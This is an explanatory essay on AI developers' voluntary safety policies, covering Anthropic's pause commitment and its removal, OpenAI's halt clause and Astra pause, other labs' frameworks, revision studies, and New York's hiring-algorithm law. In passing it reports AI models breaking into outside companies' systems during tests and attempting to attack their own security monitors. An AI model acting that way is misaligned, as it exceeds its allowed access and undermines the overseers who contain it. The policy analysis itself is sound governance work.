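Anthropic (2023) announced the policy on September 19, 2023. It covered catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make biological weapons, or a model causing devastation by acting against its designers' intentions. Most of these dangers did not exist yet, so the company made if-then commitments, which required specific safeguards if a model reached a given capability threshold. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger barriers to misuse and better protection for its weights, the numbers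 a thief would have to copy to steal it.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. In version 1.0 of the policy, it compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

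Under the pause condition, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

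### How the text changed

Version 1.0 had one narrow exception. As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on October 15, 2024, kept the basic promise but softened it in two ways. First, the section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" let executives approve interim measures when a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready. These measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, had to give the same assurance, and executives would withdraw the model only if the measures fell short. Second, the escape clause now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to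 imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. An ordinary careless competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, whereas version 1.0 had required a nearly malicious one.

Readers who did not study the footnotes would hardly have noticed the change, because Anthropic still introduced the policy in version 2.2 (May 2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

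That sentence disappeared in version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections as a commitment of its own. The more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two new documents partly took the place of the pause:

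- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and states that the goals "are not hard commitments".
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its case depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

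Four revisions followed in less than five months. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective July 8, required Anthropic to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

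### The delay condition that survives

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must delay development and deployment in two situations:

1. Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
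2. Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then delay as needed until its own highly capable models match those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

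"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, and Anthropic has defined it three times. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.1 introduced two alternative tests. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July the company narrowed the second test to exclude progress that is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

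Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in that scenario. Anthropic gave the same scenario as its reason for the rewrite.

Version 3.0 also reversed the default. Before, Anthropic had to stop unless it could point to a competitor that was crossing a threshold without proper safeguards. Now it may continue unless it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and that uncertainty now allows it to continue when before it would have had to stop.

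### The trigger Anthropic did use

The policy's other main consequence, stronger safeguards, has a better record. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer make a strong case that its model was safe without them, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to require them. ASL-3 called for tighter security around model weights and for classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

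Classifiers sometimes block harmless questions, which annoys customers, and running them required work from teams across the company that had other priorities. But Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had implemented these measures alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, believed that the policy had made Anthropic's models harder to misuse.

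A pause would have hurt Anthropic far more than ASL-3 did. The next thresholds would probably have required defences against government hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to build those in time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within about two years. In the terms used earlier, C for ASL-3 was some engineering time and irritated customers, whereas for a pause it could have been the company's place among the leading developers. F, the value of showing that the company kept its word, was much the same in both cases.

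### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial of whether models help people do dangerous biology, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to do that.

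Anthropic also argued that if it stopped and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said governments could solve this by binding all developers, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The last reason was that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security level was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 leniently, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

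The first and third reasons are more convincing. A threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger, and a company that promises the impossible will either break its promise or redefine it. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for changing the text when Anthropic did. Version 2.0 already let the company proceed if a careless competitor was about to cross a threshold, and Anthropic gave up the promise before it needed that exception. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

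### Why a heavy penalty discourages honesty

Karnofsky's main argument was that if announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop work, everyone involved at the company had a reason to conclude that it had not. He reported feeling enormous pressure to judge models incapable and safeguards adequate, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

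A small model shows how this works. Let K be the cost of the consequence that follows an honest admission, R the damage to the company if someone later shows that it wrongly denied crossing the threshold, and d the chance of that happening. A company that cares only about these costs admits the crossing if

K < d × R

Suppose R is 100 and d is 0.3, so a false denial has an expected loss of 30. If admitting the danger means losing 10 on new classifiers, the company admits it. If admitting it means losing 500 from a pause, the company denies it on the same evidence. Ambiguous tests make this worse by lowering d, because few outsiders can prove that a borderline judgment was wrong. Real companies also employ people who care about the danger itself, but they have to win an argument against colleagues who can point to the 500 lost by pausing.

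The European Commission had a similar reason not to find governments at fault over their deficits, but it proposed smaller fines, whereas Anthropic removed its penalty altogether. Anthropic could have kept a shorter pause, such as a fixed delay of some weeks before releasing any model that crossed a threshold. It could also have kept the full penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have weakened the incentive to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky's argument is a good one against having a company judge itself under threat of a very expensive penalty, but it does not show that the company should face no penalty.

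Karnofsky preferred goals that are ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment as the penalty for missing them. The early results are favourable. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals, and in October it met a third almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The third goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set this goal, so it was not trivial. Still, the company chose its goals with feasibility in mind and judged its own results, so its record may partly reflect easier goals, just as Downs's orchestra made few mistakes once it had switched to easier pieces.

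### Was a pause ever due?

The old text required Anthropic to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company could not provide, even with interim measures. The public record contains no admission that this happened, but it does include some near misses.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken several of its own testing rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and, in others, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain it had not designed the tests to give the required early warning before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal. The lapses made it a little harder to be sure that no model had crossed a threshold, though they do not show that any had. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules, doubling the interval between tests to six months and no longer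 requiring a fixed margin of warning.

Two changes in 2025 matter more. In March, version 2.1 removed Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one. Anthropic's reason was that capability thresholds did not fall neatly into levels. The commitment would have come due two months later, when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

On May 14, in version 2.2, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a dishonest employee was unlikely to cause. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because the company activated the standard that same month. Karnofsky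 later said that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If they were right, the unamended text would have required Anthropic to find an interim substitute or delay. This is the most likely case of an amendment preventing a pause, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

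Anthropic's last near miss came just before it rewrote its policy. On February 10, 2026, it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning roughly that the model could not do all the work of a junior researcher. But the company said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Crossing AI R&D-4 would not by itself have caused a pause, since the more demanding requirements began at the next threshold up. It would mainly have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case on the dangers of a model pursuing goals of its own, and the company published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

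According to Anthropic's own findings, it was never required to pause. Those findings show no breaches, so there is no rate of use after a breach to calculate, and the clause was never dormant in the strict sense of going unused despite a breach. But Anthropic made every finding itself, although it was the company that would have had to pause, and it could change the standard before applying it.

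### Was the promise binding?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects complaints from the many people who had understood the policy as a firm promise. In 2023 a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. He opened a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and by early 2026 its estimated probability was about zero.

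Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had gained from this impression. He said the company used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. If he is right, people outside the company gave up something of value in return for a promise that was not kept.

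Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed for revision. Hubinger says he claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied making a U-turn and said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky seems to have been consistent. He never expected such policies to make one company pause for long, and even Habryka accepts that Karnofsky always described them as a looser commitment than his colleagues did.

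The critics are right about the impression, which came from the company as well as from overenthusiastic employees. Anthropic told the British government that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be, which he said showed "pretty poor judgement". He also said that employees could read early discussion of a replacement by January 2025. Anthropic was still publishing the old promise, with small amendments, that May.

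Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what a promise means when the company that made it can rewrite it. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Changing the policy still took effort, since Karnofsky worked on the rewrite for about a year, and the public anger hurt the company. But the anger amounted to a few weeks of criticism, while a pause might have lasted years. Embarrassment alone can hold a company to a promise only if keeping it is less of a burden than the embarrassment of breaking it, which was apparently true of ASL-3 but not of a long pause.

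Despite the evidence he presents against Anthropic, Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon its old policy, which he considers unworkable. But he still thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

Williams and Freund also reached a mixed verdict. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway will draw less attention. They also worried that other developers would copy the retreat but not the new reports. On reflection they became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on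 the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last. They also liked the added transparency about models Anthropic uses only internally.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have done more by itself, for instance by committing to minimum spending on its roadmap goals or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company might keep modest commitments like these, because they require little sacrifice when the time comes to act on them, and anyone with access to the accounts or the minutes could check them. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames its retreat on the lack of collective action ought to campaign harder for regulation.

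### Asking the government to enforce

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. In its October roadmap, the company planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On November 30, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

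The same day, Anthropic delayed its own next model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking after Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, and that Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay came nine months after Anthropic deleted its promise to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a halt to general release, which is less disruptive than a halt to training because research can continue.

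The delay may not have cost investors anything. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement. But the rise suggests that Anthropic can afford to impose a short delay on itself as a penalty, unlike the open-ended pause in its old policy. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay that raised the share price probably doesn't meet those conditions.

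A law like the one Amodei proposes would make a government agency the enforcer instead of the company. An official who orders a delay does not lose the sales, so C would no longer include the whole sanction. The law would also bind American competitors, which removes much of the argument that a company that stops alone only helps less careful competitors, though it would not bind developers in China. A wait of 60 to 90 days is also short enough that an agency might impose it.

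Changing the enforcer would not make the tests clearer. Officials would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last or a training run too risky, using information largely from the developer. A company that once had reason to avoid admitting to itself that it had crossed a threshold would now have reason to hide this from the government. The outside testers and resident evaluators are therefore the most important part of the plan. The law also needs political support it may not get. In February, Anthropic had written that discussions about safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

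## Halt clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI still has the kind of promise that Anthropic gave up. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the highest danger level before OpenAI has worked out suitable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that one of its models might have reached that level, and it disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. No comparable halt at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is publicly known.

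### What OpenAI promised

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing dangers significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a danger with no precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

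OpenAI's halt would last only until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes its High standard in detail but contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI would have to write one itself before it could end the halt. It must also judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. The board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI is therefore responsible for enforcing the rules against itself, as Anthropic was.

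The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser, because a competitor only had to be on track to cross a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but that after the 2025 revision it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one.

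OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the European Union. Its section on safety mitigations bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not require it to stop developing one. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as sometimes going beyond what the law requires, and that framework's halt clause appears to be an example.

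### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue.

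Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 it formally designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and in the same post declared the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

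Whether OpenAI applied its halt clause is debatable. On a strict reading, halting "further development" means stopping all work on the model, which OpenAI never did. The formal finding also came on the same day as the announcement that the safeguards were sufficient, so it did not stop development for even a day. On a looser reading, the security requirements of August 7 were the missing Critical standard, and pausing the work that failed to meet them was the halt. OpenAI seems to favour the looser reading, since it promised in a later policy statement to slow or stop unsafe work "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". Because there has been only one breach, the share of breaches in which OpenAI used the clause is either zero or 100 percent, depending on the reading.

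To the company's credit, it acted on a suspicion that Astra was Critical, even though it could have waited for proof and gained valuable weeks of training.

However, OpenAI did miss its own deadline for updating the framework, which in 2025 it had expected to do before any model became Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify such practices was still in progress. OpenAI therefore had to improvise the Critical standard during the episode that the standard was supposed to govern.

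### Why OpenAI could afford to stop

OpenAI reported that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In the model of honest admission, K is what a company loses by admitting that a threshold has been crossed. Here it was some weeks of delay, whereas Anthropic's leaders had feared a halt lasting years.

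Denial had also become riskier for OpenAI, because the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders reason to doubt any assurance that its next model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored their urgency.

Admitting the danger may have helped OpenAI's reputation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that the company could boast about how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. That may be part of the explanation, but the danger was real. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a working attack that took control of the computer running it.

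The case for resuming training rested largely on OpenAI's own tests. In one, designed after the break-in, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wanted to resume training and had itself chosen the tests and judged the results. Other safeguards also had to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse.

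OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a much smaller halt clause than the one in the company's framework. The system alerts staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff will probably use this rule far more often than the company uses the framework's clause, because pausing is the default and usually interrupts only one job.

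### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind weakened its halt clause early on. In its first framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other protective steps. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may involve" such a hold. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This escape clause is wider than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind could use it even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

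Meta's framework of February 2025 was firmer because it said the company would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold. However, a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta's would no longer be unique and would not trigger the halt. This works like an escape clause that Meta could use without announcing it.

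xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would materially increase the chance of a catastrophe. That concerns a model already in use, so it would do little to stop xAI from training a more dangerous one.

None of these three companies gave an outside body the final decision. All three revised their frameworks in 2026, so some of this wording may have changed.

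Vague wording is common across the industry. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, but only twelve have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision.

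A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54 percent. The youth of the field therefore does not fully explain the low scores, because other developers had already written stronger commitments. The scores are a limited measure of safety because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They also took their criteria from a proposal that one of them had helped write, and their scores predate the 2026 revisions.

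### Changes that readers cannot see

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first, and outsiders may not notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. He collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, followed 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions, and recorded whether each was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added. He then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, would learn about each material change.

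Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place. Readers could not fully identify 64 percent of material changes from the company's account, including cases in which the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies did not mention 30 percent of material changes at all. Readers could not fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

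The results for the four companies vary widely. In this table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Hard to identify (strict) | Not mentioned (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
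| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

OpenAI's revision was the most one-sided. In its first framework, the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second left outside testing to the company's discretion, and the company didn't mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds, which makes it easier to deny that the threshold has been crossed. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating research. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

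Meta's latest revision and Google DeepMind's 3.1, however, strengthened more commitments than they weakened. The 75 percent figure also leaves out new commitments. When those are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. That is still a lot for documents that are supposed to bind the companies that wrote them, but it is less severe than the 75 percent figure suggests. The count also doesn't measure how much each change matters, since removing a halt clause counts the same as removing a minor reporting duty.

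The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the independent checks. The codings agreed closely on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The strict figure depends on that distinction, and it falls to 49 percent if whole sections are counted instead of single commitments. The lenient figure is more reliable, since the models' codings mostly matched Zhu's on which changes the companies had not mentioned.

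Zhu does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, since people who write lists of changes may be prouder of what they added. He proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic comes closest to this by publishing marked-up copies of most revisions, but it did not do so for the version that removed its pause commitment. A company could still weaken a halt clause, but a complete list would make it harder to do so quietly just before the clause applied.

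### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its April 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and worried that the final stage of building it would become a race with no time for safety. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to individual agreements.

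The idea partly answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because a developer that joins a careful rival makes that rival stronger.

As an enforcement clause, however, the promise has almost every weakness described so far. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, whether AGI is near and which of them is ahead. In a close race, each company can sincerely believe it is ahead. Nobody could easily prove OpenAI wrong, so the chance of exposure (d) is close to zero, while keeping the promise would mean giving up most of the company's business (K). OpenAI also had much less to lose when it made the promise in 2018, as a nonprofit laboratory with no commercial product. There is no public record of OpenAI ever finding that the condition was met.

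### Dismissing the chief executive

The directors of OpenAI did use one of their powers, but lost the dispute that followed. On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their formal authority was almost complete. Investors and employees had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to profits.

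But Altman and the staff could leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, the directors had said that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". One signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

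A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the directors had acted within their authority, and that they acted because of a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore did not test a safety clause, but it does show that an enforcer with full legal power may still depend on the people it is acting against.

In the model used so far, a sanction is final once applied. If the target can get it reversed, the expected penalty is smaller. In the earlier example, a sanction of 200 with a 60 percent chance of enforcement gave an expected penalty of 120, enough to deter a breach worth 100. If half of such sanctions are reversed within days, the expected penalty falls to 60 and the target breaches.

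This matters for the halt clause because the board is the last check on the chief executive under the *Preparedness Framework*. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular leader, and directors could use test results to justify it to staff. A halt of many months would be harder to sustain, since it would threaten the value of employees' shares and give rivals a chance to recruit staff.

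Employees may be more sympathetic to a slowdown now than they were in 2023. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, told Business Insider that OpenAI's pause had not weakened the case for government action. According to The Next Web, the employee argued that slowing down is a luxury for leading companies and doubted that xAI would ever do it voluntarily.

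## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has been able to fine employers that screen job applicants with software that no independent auditor has tested for bias. Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require such tests of commercial hiring tools, so there are already several years of its record to examine. A public agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, is responsible for enforcing it, whereas OpenAI and its rivals are responsible for enforcing their own halt clauses. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and in the law's first two years the agency received very few complaints and rarely acted.

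### Duties and fines

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or recommend people, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021):

1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
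2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
3. At least ten business days beforehand, it must tell applicants and employees who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The bias audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In a worked example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants advance, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023)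 confirms that an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the text leaves unclear whether to count violations by tool, job posting or applicant. The law creates no new right for applicants to sue, but preserves any they already have.

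### Who decides that the law applies

The agency's rule narrowed the law's coverage. A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and the interview and the applicant's experience 30 percent each. It does not apply if the employer instead gives the score and the interview 40 percent each and experience 20 percent, provided the score never overrules other conclusions. The software and everything the applicant sees are the same in both cases.

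An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone or explain why, and nobody checks its decision unless the agency investigates. The rule on recovering executives' pay requires more disclosure. A company that corrects its accounts has had to tick a box if the correction required it to check whether any executive owed money back, even when none did.

### What the students found

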